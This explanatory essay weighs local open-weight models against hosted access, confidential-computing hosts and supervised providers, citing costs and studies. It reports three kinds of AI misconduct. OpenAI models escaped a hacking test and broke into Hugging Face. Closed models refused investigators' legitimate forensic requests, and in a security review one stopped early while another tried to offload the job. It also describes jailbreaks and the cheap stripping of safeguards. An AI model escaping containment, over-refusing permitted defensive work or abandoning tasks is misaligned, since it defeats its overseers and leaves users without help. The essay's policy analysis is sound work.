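In the garage example, the mechanic had the same weights as the chain, but the leading AI companies have models that nobody else can download or even rent. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), with data on how well the company's models predict text at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training. He was responding to similar data from OpenAI, which included an unreleased November model. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released.

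Even requiring companies to publish model weights might not remove this advantage. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes a law that would require this for any model offered to the public but exempt models used only internally, so a company could keep its best model for its own research.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more hardware) has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, less than outsiders had estimated. This counts against the argument from computing power, because methods can spread through published papers and employees who change jobs, and cheaper training lets more developers afford to make good models and give them away. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN worried that cheaper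 training would undermine plans to control AI by monitoring large data centres. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models could have used more operations, since the figure covers only "most" of them.

Training that is cheap for a company is still far beyond an individual's means. An H100 can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one chip would need about 8,000 years to do 10²⁶ operations. A start-up with 8,000 chips would need a year. OpenAI would need less than two days if it could use all its 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Cheaper training could therefore give the mechanic more models to choose from, but she won't be training one from scratch.

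Kaplan adds that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Amodei. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a company with more chips can run more of them. It may also gain more from the results, because many improvements do little for small training runs and a lot for large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which using only some of a model's weights for each token makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Other improvements help at any size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports experiments in which some methods measurably improved small models, while the benefits of others appeared only as computing power increased.

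Computing power also affects what a company can do with weights that everyone has. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Those attempts need a lot of chips. If the garage chain trained its downloaded model this way, it would soon have a better one than the mechanic's, although both started with the same file.

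### A fallback doesn't have to be as good

People who favour local models can accept most of this but still say it misses their point. The film critic can cancel her subscription without running 100,000 copies of a model. Even though her local model was worse than the hosted one, having it meant she would pay no more than $30 a month for the hosted one.

A fallback is especially useful when access disappears. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and the British government has since been assessing how losing the best American models would affect the country, Kahn reports. A British company with a local model could have kept working during the restriction, though less well. The security researcher Niels Provos cited the loss of Fable 5 as a reason to use open-weight models, which no government can revoke once people have them, according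 to the news site Noqta. This is compatible with Amodei's argument, because he was describing who holds power across society, which is a larger matter than one customer's ability to refuse bad terms.

Still, a fallback does less to limit the provider's power if hosted models improve faster. Suppose that in a few years the critic's local model is worth $400 a month to her and the hosted one $1,000. She is much better off than before, because she can count on $400 of help whatever the provider does. But the most the provider can charge her has risen from $30 to $600. If the companies with the most chips also push up the price of hardware, as Patel expects, replacing her computer will cost more too.

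A local model can become less useful as a fallback when competitors get better models, even if the local model itself doesn't change. A model that is 70% as good may be 70% as useful for summarising the mechanic's notes, but almost useless when she bids against garages that have a better one.

A fallback also protects her more as a customer than as a worker. She can leave an AI provider that treats her badly, but having a model at home doesn't give employers a new reason to hire her or make the government more dependent on her taxes. Drago and Laine, and Kulveit and his colleagues, mainly worry about people losing the leverage that comes from being needed. To keep that leverage, she would need to offer something that a company with 100,000 copies of a model can't produce for itself, or have enough political power that she doesn't have to.

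## The case for guaranteed access and competing hosts

Most of the world's AI chips are in companies' data centres and will probably stay there. Some writers conclude that people should worry less about owning a machine and more about the terms on which they use other people's. On this view, the film critic needs to be able to leave a provider without losing her model, keep the operator from reading her drafts, and have some say in whom the model serves, all of which she could get without buying a graphics card.

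### Letting outsiders retrain closed models

Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who supports AI representatives, made a proposal of this kind in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). The post responds to Drago and Laine and to Kulveit's group, and he says he spent about an hour and a half on it. He first suggests mandatory interoperability, a law or norm that would require AI companies to let outsiders customise their models, including what the models aim for and whom they serve.

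Outsiders would need much deeper access than a chat window gives them. Greenblatt wants them to be able to choose how fine-tuning scores each token, adjust all the weights, and attach small networks that read the model's internal state. The developer could offer this on its own servers, with independent inspectors checking that it hadn't tampered with anything. Or it could give its weights to several secure third parties, which would run the service. He thinks the second option might be more robust.

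Suppose the mechanic suspects that her assistant recommends parts from whichever supplier pays its provider. Under this rule, several small firms could each sell a version of the same leading model, retrained to serve garage owners, and she could switch firms if hers started taking suppliers' money. She would get a much stronger model than her own computer could run, and the developer would still be paid. Greenblatt thinks AI companies could make roughly as much profit as they do now, so they would have less reason to fight the rule than a law forcing them to publish their weights. He compares the rule to the separation of networks from services in telecoms and utilities, and to Chromium, the shared software underneath many competing web browsers.

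Some developers already sell a limited version of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a closed model that customers can fine-tune through the developer's servers. But OpenAI offers this by choice and can stop.

Third-party hosting requires a way to run a model without being able to copy it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes one, in which the chips isolate the model so that even the machine's administrators can't inspect it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, covers protecting the developer's weights as well as the customer's data.

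Retraining that changes whom a model serves could also teach it to help make a bioweapon. Greenblatt would therefore keep a separate layer of protection against such misuse, as narrow as possible. He also wants developers to sell access as a commodity, without terms of service that give them much control over customers, or at least to be open about how they ban people. Whoever wrote the protective layer's rules would still have some power over everyone's models, and would surely face pressure to broaden the rules.

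One commenter on the post pointed out that closed AI concentrates power because developers collect the profits and use better models than the public can. The right to fine-tune a released model doesn't directly change either. Another commenter replied that competition among the firms doing the retraining might take some of the developers' profit, and that this arrangement could let people safely use models that would be too dangerous to publish. Greenblatt instead suggests narrowing the gap between public and internal models by pressing companies to release models more often.

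### A representative for everyone

Greenblatt's other main proposal is to give each person an AI representative that is loyal to them and about as capable as anyone else's. He thinks this would solve most of the problem if people got their representatives before losing their power. A representative would help its owner use the power she already has, without having to make her work valuable again. For instance, it could invest her savings as well as a rich person's adviser would. It could also warn shareholders that they were losing control of a company, or voters that they were losing control of a government. As the previous section described, Kulveit replies that companies and states would have stronger representatives.

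Drago and Laine's plan instead relies on spreading AI through the economy as a tool that makes people better at their work. Greenblatt doubts that this deserves much effort, because companies already have huge incentives to build such tools. The tools might prolong the period in which people working with AI still add value, but they would also speed up AI development, so the gain could be small. Drago and Laine cite Cursor as a good example, but Greenblatt says it isn't a positive development for these concerns. He also doubts that local data matters much, or that local and open models can keep up with the big companies' models.

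In the comments, Laine welcomed the interoperability proposal and said it might be new to him. But he argued that technology depends more on people's choices than Greenblatt assumes, and asked Greenblatt what he thought of Hayek's point about local knowledge. Greenblatt declined to continue the discussion.

The main objection in the comments is that powerful people would dismantle the scheme. While AI is fairly weak, how much a person benefits from it depends on her skill and spare time. A tired worker with a chatbot would face corporate lawyers and officials who work full-time on getting their way. The commenter expects that by the time AI is so good that her skill no longer matters, she will already have lost her power. Meanwhile, somebody has to train loyal models for everyone and pay to run them, and everyone in power would want to take over that system. A government could make the reasonable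 demand that all representatives put its laws before their owners' wishes, and then rewrite the laws. Even a perfectly loyal representative might achieve little for an owner with no job and nothing to bargain with.

Another commenter replied that the powerful aren't a single group. Politicians need support from rival factions to change a law, and some of those factions would want to protect the scheme. This argument seems more convincing for interoperability than for representatives. An interoperability rule would create companies that earn money by retraining other companies' models, and they would lobby to keep the rule. Unemployed people with subsidised representatives would have less money for lobbying, although they could still vote.

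### Leaving a host without losing the model

People who use open-weight models through a hosting company already have part of what Greenblatt wants. If the critic's host doubles its price for Kimi K3, she can move to another, and take her adapter if she has the file and the new host accepts it. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude gets a model with different strengths, manner and refusals, and no competitor could offer GPT-4o to the users who missed it. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), hosted open-weight models also limit what closed providers can charge, even if few customers move.

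Hosts of the same model can give quite different results because they quantise it differently, run different software and cut off slow answers at different points. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same tasks to competing hosts of six open-weight models. For one small Llama model, the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. On a set of maths problems, hosts of the larger Llama 3.3 scored from 40% to 75%. One host of that model was nearly normal on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning.

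Customers who paid more got faster responses, but not better accuracy or reliability. He and colleagues found almost no correlation between a host's price and its accuracy (+0.05), but a fairly strong one between higher prices and shorter waits (−0.61). A customer who always chose the cheapest host would have fallen more than five percentage points short of the best one in 28% of model-task combinations, compared with 17% for a customer who always chose the most expensive. A customer who tested the hosts first and chose the cheapest good one could typically have paid half the top price.

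The results also went out of date. After 13 days the best choice had changed in 4 of 17 cases, mostly because hosts had become more or less available, limited customers' use or left the market. Few people will run benchmarks on their provider every fortnight. He and colleagues have written software that does the testing automatically and sends work to a cheap host only after the host has done well enough on that kind of task. Without such a tool, customers may not notice that a host is bad, even though they could easily leave it.

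### What still ties a user down

Many people already use several assistants. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% regularly used different ones for different tasks. These people could probably leave any one provider without much trouble, but leaving is harder for someone who has told a single assistant everything for two years.

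Part of the difficulty is memory, the notes an assistant keeps about its user. ChatGPT saves most of these without being asked, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). In September, OpenAI began showing users a summary by default instead of the separate entries, though they can switch back. The file users get when they export their data leaves the entries out, as far as *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) could establish. The critic could ask ChatGPT what it has stored about her and paste the answer into another assistant, but she couldn't be sure the answer was complete.

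Connected accounts and tools also make it harder to switch providers. Google has linked Gemini's memory to its email and documents, so a user who moves to another assistant may have to set up those links again or do without them. Programmers have a similar problem because each provider has its own format for letting a model use tools. Mozilla.ai makes a free tool that lets them change providers by editing one line of a settings file. Its chief executive, John Dickerson, advises everyone to keep an open-weight model in reserve because, as he says in *Sovereign AI*, providers "can turn off access to things. And they do". Mozilla.ai's tool doesn't make the new model behave like the old one, though, and most people don't write software.

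Habit is another reason people stay with an assistant. Claude's regular users were the least likely in Zou's survey to attribute their choice to habit, but even they gave it a middling 3.3 as a reason. Leaving may also be painful for people who have confided in an assistant about their health or relationships. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that a legal right to take this history to a competitor would make people less dependent on one company. Although this is only a prediction, it suggests a fairly modest law that would help people whether or not Greenblatt's larger one passed.

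Moving data also creates a danger. If a person gives one new assistant all her records from shops, social media and old assistants, the company that runs it will know more about her than any of the others did. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) raises this problem and suggests local models as one way around it. Another way is to use a host that can't read the data it receives.

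### How a host can prove what it runs

Such hosts use confidential computing, in which the chips themselves keep the operator out. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* and Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The host loads the model and its software into an enclave, a protected part of the machine. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator who copies it gets only scrambled data.
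2. The software in the enclave creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It then signs a report that ties the fingerprint to the public key. This is called attestation.
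4. The user's app checks that the signature traces back to the chipmaker, and that the fingerprint matches the one published for the host's open-source code. Tinfoil fingerprints the weights as well, so that it can't quietly substitute a cheaper model.
5. If everything matches, the app sends the prompt over a connection that only the enclave can decrypt. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (November 2026), Micah Lee, a security engineer and journalist, describes using Maple, a service that hosts open-weight models. He says he gets no money from Maple. He chose its $20-a-month plan, which offers several models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, along with a chat page and a desktop program that can work with files and write code. When he asked Maple for a list of the organisations that can verify accounts on the social network Bluesky,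 it found the list hard to get and wrote a program to compile one.

Lee says using Maple is as easy as using Claude and doesn't require an expensive computer. Bednar estimates that two small Nvidia machines able to run a good open-weight model cost about $10,000, or at least $460 a month over two years with electricity. Some people would pay for privacy. When Zou asked users to choose between hypothetical subscriptions, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, more than they valued keeping the conversations out of training or avoiding sponsored answers.

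Maple also offers a version of DeepSeek without its safeguards against use in hacking, which Lee recommends for security research. Its users, including any criminals, avoid both the developer's limits and the host's surveillance. A host can't offer a closed model this way unless the model's developer agrees.

### Whom the user still has to trust

The user no longer has to take the host's word for everything, but she does have to trust the chipmakers. Maple says its users must trust Amazon, Nvidia and Maple's own published code. The AI developer Cohere's *Security Model* says customers needn't trust Cohere or the cloud company, but must trust Nvidia's hardware, an Intel service that checks the attestations, the process that builds the software, and their own device. Most people can't check published code themselves, so they also rely on someone else to have checked it.

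A chipmaker could in theory sign a false report for a host. Bednar thinks none would risk its reputation to help a small company spy on its customers. That seems right, though a government might be harder to refuse. Physical attacks are a more immediate worry. Tinfoil acknowledges that researchers with access to the machines have extracted keys from AMD's system and forged attestations from Intel's. The data centre's own staff have the easiest access.

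Mistakes by the host may matter more than either. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the enclaves Meta built to let WhatsApp summarise private messages, and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint, so a dishonest employee could have used them to run code that copied every message without changing the fingerprint. In another, an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have reused its old attestation indefinitely to run a fake server. Meta fixed the serious problems before launch, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

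Smaller hosts have had similar problems. Bednar, who wrote a program for connecting privately to the host Venice, found that Venice's attestation didn't cover the weights or the software that served them. He also couldn't rule out that somebody had a key for logging in to the enclave. The website *Is private inference real yet?* tests several hosts every day and gives some much better marks than others. It records that in May 2026 a customer's program caught NEAR AI, one of those hosts, answering requests for a DeepSeek model with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. So the checks can catch a cheating host if somebody runs them.

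Even with a well-built enclave, Tinfoil can see who its customers are, where they connect from, which models they use and how much they write. The company also learns when a conversation in its chat service breaks certain rules, though not what was in it. If the model searches the web, the search company receives the query. With a court order, the police could get the account records and encrypted copies of old chats, which Tinfoil says it can't decrypt. That is still much less than OpenAI had to hand over in the Tumbler Ridge case.

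### Who can still cut off access

An enclave keeps its host from reading prompts, but the host can still shut it down. Tinfoil says it may suspend or end a customer's access, and that the cloud companies it rents from can do the same to Tinfoil. A government could order Tinfoil or the cloud companies to stop providing service.

The critic loses access to an open-weight model only if every host stops offering it to her, because its developer can't take the weights back. With a closed model, the developer can withdraw its permission even if the model runs inside an enclave, which is why Greenblatt wants a legal duty to sell access.

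Competition among hosts also depends on whether they can get chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic outbid them, as Patel expects, some hosts will close and the rest will charge more. The critic would still have the right to leave her host, but she would have fewer others to choose from. Greenblatt's rule would be affected less, since the developers would have the chips. If every host closed, the critic could still use a copy of the weights on her own disk, as long as she had a machine that could run it.

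## The case for keeping the strongest models with supervised providers

Nobody can take back the copy of the weights on the critic's disk, which she likes, but nobody can take back a criminal's copy either. Some people therefore conclude that developers shouldn't publish the weights of the strongest models, at least not straight away.

Suppose a gang uses a model to break into hospitals. If the model is hosted, its provider may notice the requests, ban the accounts and train the model to refuse similar ones. In the worst case, it can withdraw the model for everyone. If the gang has downloaded the weights, the developer may never hear about the attacks, and it can't do anything about the copies people already have. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that open weights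 have real benefits, but warns that a developer who releases them permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, fix the model later or withdraw it.

The strongest version of this argument applies only to models with dangerous abilities. Its main premise is that a developer can release withheld weights later but can't take back weights it has published, so waiting keeps both options open while nobody knows how dangerous a model is. The argument doesn't require a ban on open models, which Americans have been debating. It also doesn't assume that AI companies are trustworthy, because a government or independent inspectors would supervise them.

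### Rules written for data centres

In *Local AI Governance*, Sokhansanj (2025) argues that nearly all oversight of AI assumes that identifiable companies run the models in data centres. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A European regulator would probably never notice a small model derived from one of these on somebody's laptop. The EU and China also require labels on AI-generated content, but people running their own models can leave the labels out. Some licences forbid uses such as disinformation, but companies usually enforce them by cutting customers off, which they can't do when the model runs on the customer's computer. To enforce the rules at home, the authorities would have to monitor people's computers, which Sokhansanj thinks would be impractical and would violate people's rights.

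Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Sokhansanj cites experiments in which researchers cheaply removed almost all of these refusals from open models, with little loss of ability. In his own informal test, nearly all the hosted models refused to write election disinformation, while local ones generally complied. Most local models did refuse requests for violent political material, with the clear exception of one that someone had altered to remove its safeguards. In another case, somebody trained a model on a notoriously hateful internet forum. Hugging Face soon took it down, but people could still download it elsewhere.

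Sokhansanj is most concerned about disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. He concedes that the evidence on local models is thin, because misuse is hard to trace and most research has examined closed models. When he wrote, nobody had reported a real case of generative AI being used to make a harmful biological or chemical material.

After this diagnosis, his six proposals are surprisingly mild:

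- voluntary labels for AI-generated content, with standards set by open-source groups and professions such as journalism
- optional safety software on the user's machine, which a parent or a therapist, for instance, could configure
- public monitoring of open-source projects, to give early warning of dangerous ones
- overlapping oversight by regulators, standards bodies, model repositories, unions and others
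- a direct part in writing the rules for the people whom AI affects
- legal "safe harbours", which would shield developers and users from some lawsuits if they took reasonable precautions

None of these proposals would stop a gang that already has the weights, since it would leave the optional software switched off. The safe harbours may be the most useful, because they would give honest developers a reason to test models before releasing them. Sokhansanj calls the proposals a starting point, and he wants to keep the privacy and independence that local models provide. A reader who accepts his diagnosis but thinks a catastrophe is likely would want stronger measures.

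### How much one more model adds

The harm from releasing a model depends partly on what attackers can already get. Marginal risk is the harm that the release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If criminals would manage 1,000 break-ins a year with existing tools and 1,050 if they also had the new model, the marginal risk is the extra 50 break-ins. If defenders used the same model to prevent 80 other break-ins, releasing it would make people slightly safer.

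People disagree about which AI capabilities count as already available. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, says its new Kimi K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months, so releasing it doesn't extend what AI can do. But criminals can't easily use a closed model for hacking if its safeguards work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-weight model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is still a reason to compare a new open model with other open models. K3.1 Pro does fairly well by that standard too, because an open model from DeepSeek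 scored higher on Moonshot's own hacking test.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase. If every release makes attackers 2% more effective than the last one did, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, even though attackers are twice as effective after 35 releases.

### What half a year buys defenders

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On an index that combines several tests, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models had by then reached 171, but they caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

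AISI had found a gap of four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It used different tests and older open models, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show that the gap has grown again. By both estimates, defenders have roughly half a year from when a closed model first has a particular hacking ability to when an open model matches it.

Anthropic tried to use this period when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, by giving the model to selected defenders first. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, Fasano and colleagues report. If Anthropic had published the weights instead, attackers could have started looking for vulnerabilities the same day.

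However, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the repair reaches their computer. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studied the Firefox browser, whose developers publish repairs before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used the published repairs to produce working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Half a year may therefore be plenty for a company that updates its software every week, but far too little for a hospital with machines that nobody has updated in years.

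A shorter gap also makes it less useful to restrict closed models, because defenders gain little time if an open model matches the closed one a month later. Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight models were already close enough to make the debate over access to Mythos moot, though that probably goes too far, given what the defenders found. For restrictions to gain defenders more time, the developers of open models would have to wait as well. At least one developer, Z.ai, did delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

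### Removing the hacking lessons from Kimi

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro safer before releasing it openly. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during its later training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the problems the model practised on. It removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary programming material.

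Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the success rate by 57 percentage points since K3, and the cuts lowered it by fewer than 10. A model that can find a subtle mistake in a large program and write code to test it already has much of what hacking requires. Moonshot could perhaps have removed more of the hacking ability by cutting general programming too, but programming is one of the main reasons people want the model.

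This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build safety into the weights. AISI says people who have the weights can often easily undo a model's refusal training. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, also found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should last longer than teaching refusals, because the model then has less dangerous knowledge to unlock. This might work better in parts of biology than in hacking, because the dangerous knowledge there is more specialised and further from everyday skills. For hacking, a provider that hosts the model can check requests and watch for suspicious accounts, but Moonshot can't do either for the copies people download.

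The cuts probably made the model a little worse at defence too, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. Moonshot argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review, and that hacking ability should spread gradually rather than stay with a few companies.

### When closed models refused the defenders

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and took thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first sent the log to leading closed models, but it was full of real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards treated the investigators like attackers and blocked the requests. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying they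 "refused a large part of that work".

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. It let them do in hours what would usually have taken days, and the passwords and other credentials in the log never left the company.

The intruders were OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. A leading provider had failed to contain its own closed models, another provider's closed models refused to help the victim, and an open-weight model helped instead. Supervision would have to cover how companies use models internally as well as what they sell.

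Hugging Face says the incident isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an emergency. Providers could also approve defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but small companies are less likely to be approved. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a milder case, in which a team asked two closed models for a security review of its own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other tried to hand the job to a less capable model.

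### Hardening society instead

Drago and Laine take catastrophic misuse seriously, but fear that preventing it by concentrating AI in a few hands would cause the intelligence curse. They would rather harden society so that attacks are less likely to succeed, whoever has the models. For example, software companies could use AI to repair flaws faster, and laboratories that sell DNA could check orders for dangerous sequences. These defences would also work against stolen models, foreign governments' models and closed models that escape from tests.

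It is becoming clearer how well hardening works in cybersecurity. In early October Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and he saw little public evidence of a disaster more than a month after its release. A rush of critical flaws was then disclosed in widely used software, which some people called "Black October", followed by a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes the software industry will have to make. Since attackers and defenders use closed models too, it is hard to tell how much of the trouble open ones have caused.

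Defences take longer to strengthen in biology than in software. A software company can send a security fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and make, and people have to agree to take it. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger for a model that could help someone start an epidemic than for one that is good at finding software flaws.

### Who supervises the supervisors

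A provider that can watch, correct and withdraw a model has these powers over honest customers as well as criminals. Sokhansanj notes that restrictions on hosted models often block legitimate uses, including education and political organising. He also argues that large technology companies already influence which social problems get attention and which solutions people consider, and that local AI could help offset this.

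Government supervision might restrain AI providers, but it wouldn't protect people from the government itself. An official who can order a provider to cut off a gang can also order it to cut off journalists or an opposition party. Journalists and opposition parties would be safer with models whose weights nobody can take back.

Waiting may not keep both options open, because a few companies or officials could use the time to entrench themselves and might then never allow the release. Kulveit and his colleagues worry about this kind of permanent loss of control. The argument for supervised providers is most convincing when it is limited to a delay of some months, for models with particular dangerous abilities, with a date or a test that ends it. It is much weaker as a case for leaving the best models with the same few companies indefinitely.

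Such a limited rule would barely affect what most people run at home today. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion weights and would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight. The critic would notice the delay if she used such a model through a hosting company, but it would never have fit on her laptop.

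## What a personal computer can run, and at what cost

Which models the critic can run at home depends mostly on how much memory her computer has and how quickly its chip can read it. She can work out both limits from figures that developers and computer makers publish.

### Fitting a model into memory

To run at a good speed, a model needs all its weights in memory, which takes

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

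A Mac Studio with Apple's M4 Max chip can have 128 GB of memory. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes 13.5 GB. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about local models, runs a Qwen model of this size on his laptop. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion weights and takes about 60 GB, so it fits on the Mac too. Amazon's open-weight Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and takes about 550 GB, more than four times the Mac's memory.

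Storing weights at 4 bits lowers accuracy somewhat. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a large study of local models, found that scores fell by about 2.5 percentage points with each halving of the bits, from 16 to 8 and then to 4. The loss is usually worth accepting for the memory it saves. On a set of graduate-level questions, Qwen3-14B scored 54.5% at 16 bits and 49.0% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version needs only 7 GB, less than the 8 GB that the much smaller Qwen3-4B needs at 16 bits to score 48.5%.

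A program can partly get around the memory limit by leaving some of a model on disk and fetching weights when it needs them. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the journalist Federico Viticci, who reports about 17 tokens a second for Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B on a Mac mini with 16 GB of memory. At 4 bits per weight, that model takes 17.5 GB, slightly more than the machine has, but it uses only about 3 billion weights for each token. A model that needed most of its weights from disk for every token would be very slow.

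Users can also link several computers. Apple says a cluster of Mac Studios can run models up to three times as fast as a single machine. Three Mac Studios with 512 GB each would just about hold Kimi K3.1 Pro and cost around $67,000 in total.

### How fast the model can write

To produce a token, the chip has to read every active weight from memory. When it serves one person, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets the top speed:

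tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights

The M4 Max chip can read 546 GB from memory each second, a rate called its memory bandwidth. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If the model has 27 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, the chip reads 13.5 GB per token and can generate at most about 40 tokens a second, which is several times faster than most people read.

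gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion weights for each token, or 2.5 GB, so its limit is a little over 200 tokens a second. It needs more than four times the memory of the 27-billion-weight model, but it can write about five times as fast. Models of this kind suit computers like the Mac Studio, which have a lot of memory but read it much more slowly than data-centre chips do.

Actual speeds are lower, because the chip can't always read at full speed and has other work to do. A small model can raise them by predicting the next few tokens, which the large model then checks together in a single reading of its weights. If the large model accepts three tokens per reading on average, the critic's text could arrive nearly three times as fast. The gain is smaller when the text is hard to predict.

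### Long documents and agents

The critic will notice the computer slowing down if she gives it a long document. To avoid repeating calculations, the program stores some results for every token in the conversation and reads them all back to generate each new token. With Qwen3-32B, these results take up about a quarter of a megabyte per token. The model's weights take 16 GB at 4 bits, and after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the stored results take another 26 GB. The Mac must then read 42 GB for each new token instead of 16 GB, so its top speed drops from 34 tokens a second to 13. Many newer models store less, for instance because some of their layers use only recent text.

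The computer also has to process the document before it can write anything. It can process many tokens at once, so the speed of this step depends more on how fast the chip does arithmetic. Each token takes about two operations per active weight, or about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ operations for a 27-billion-weight model and a 100,000-token document. A chip that does 30 trillion operations a second would need about three minutes.

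An agent makes both problems worse, because it reads files, runs programs, reads the results and tries again. If it writes 100,000 tokens during a job, the 27-billion-weight model needs at least 40 minutes for the writing alone, while gpt-oss-120b needs about eight minutes. The wait may not bother someone who leaves the agent working overnight, but it probably will bother someone who wants to correct it as it goes.

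Small local models can already do some programming with an agent. Boykis, in *Running local models is good now*, reports that Google's Gemma 4 26B gave her about 75% of the accuracy and speed of frontier models at this work. Her tasks included splitting a script into five or six modules and writing tests. This is one developer's estimate from fairly small jobs, but she could do more with this model than with earlier local ones, which had been useful to her mainly for answering questions.

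### What the machines cost

Computers with this much memory have become much more expensive because AI data centres are buying up the same kind of memory. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for running AI, cost $3,999 at launch. *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) reports that the 128 GB version now costs $6,995, and even a version with half the memory costs $4,999. *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that prices for hosted models held steady or fell over the same period.

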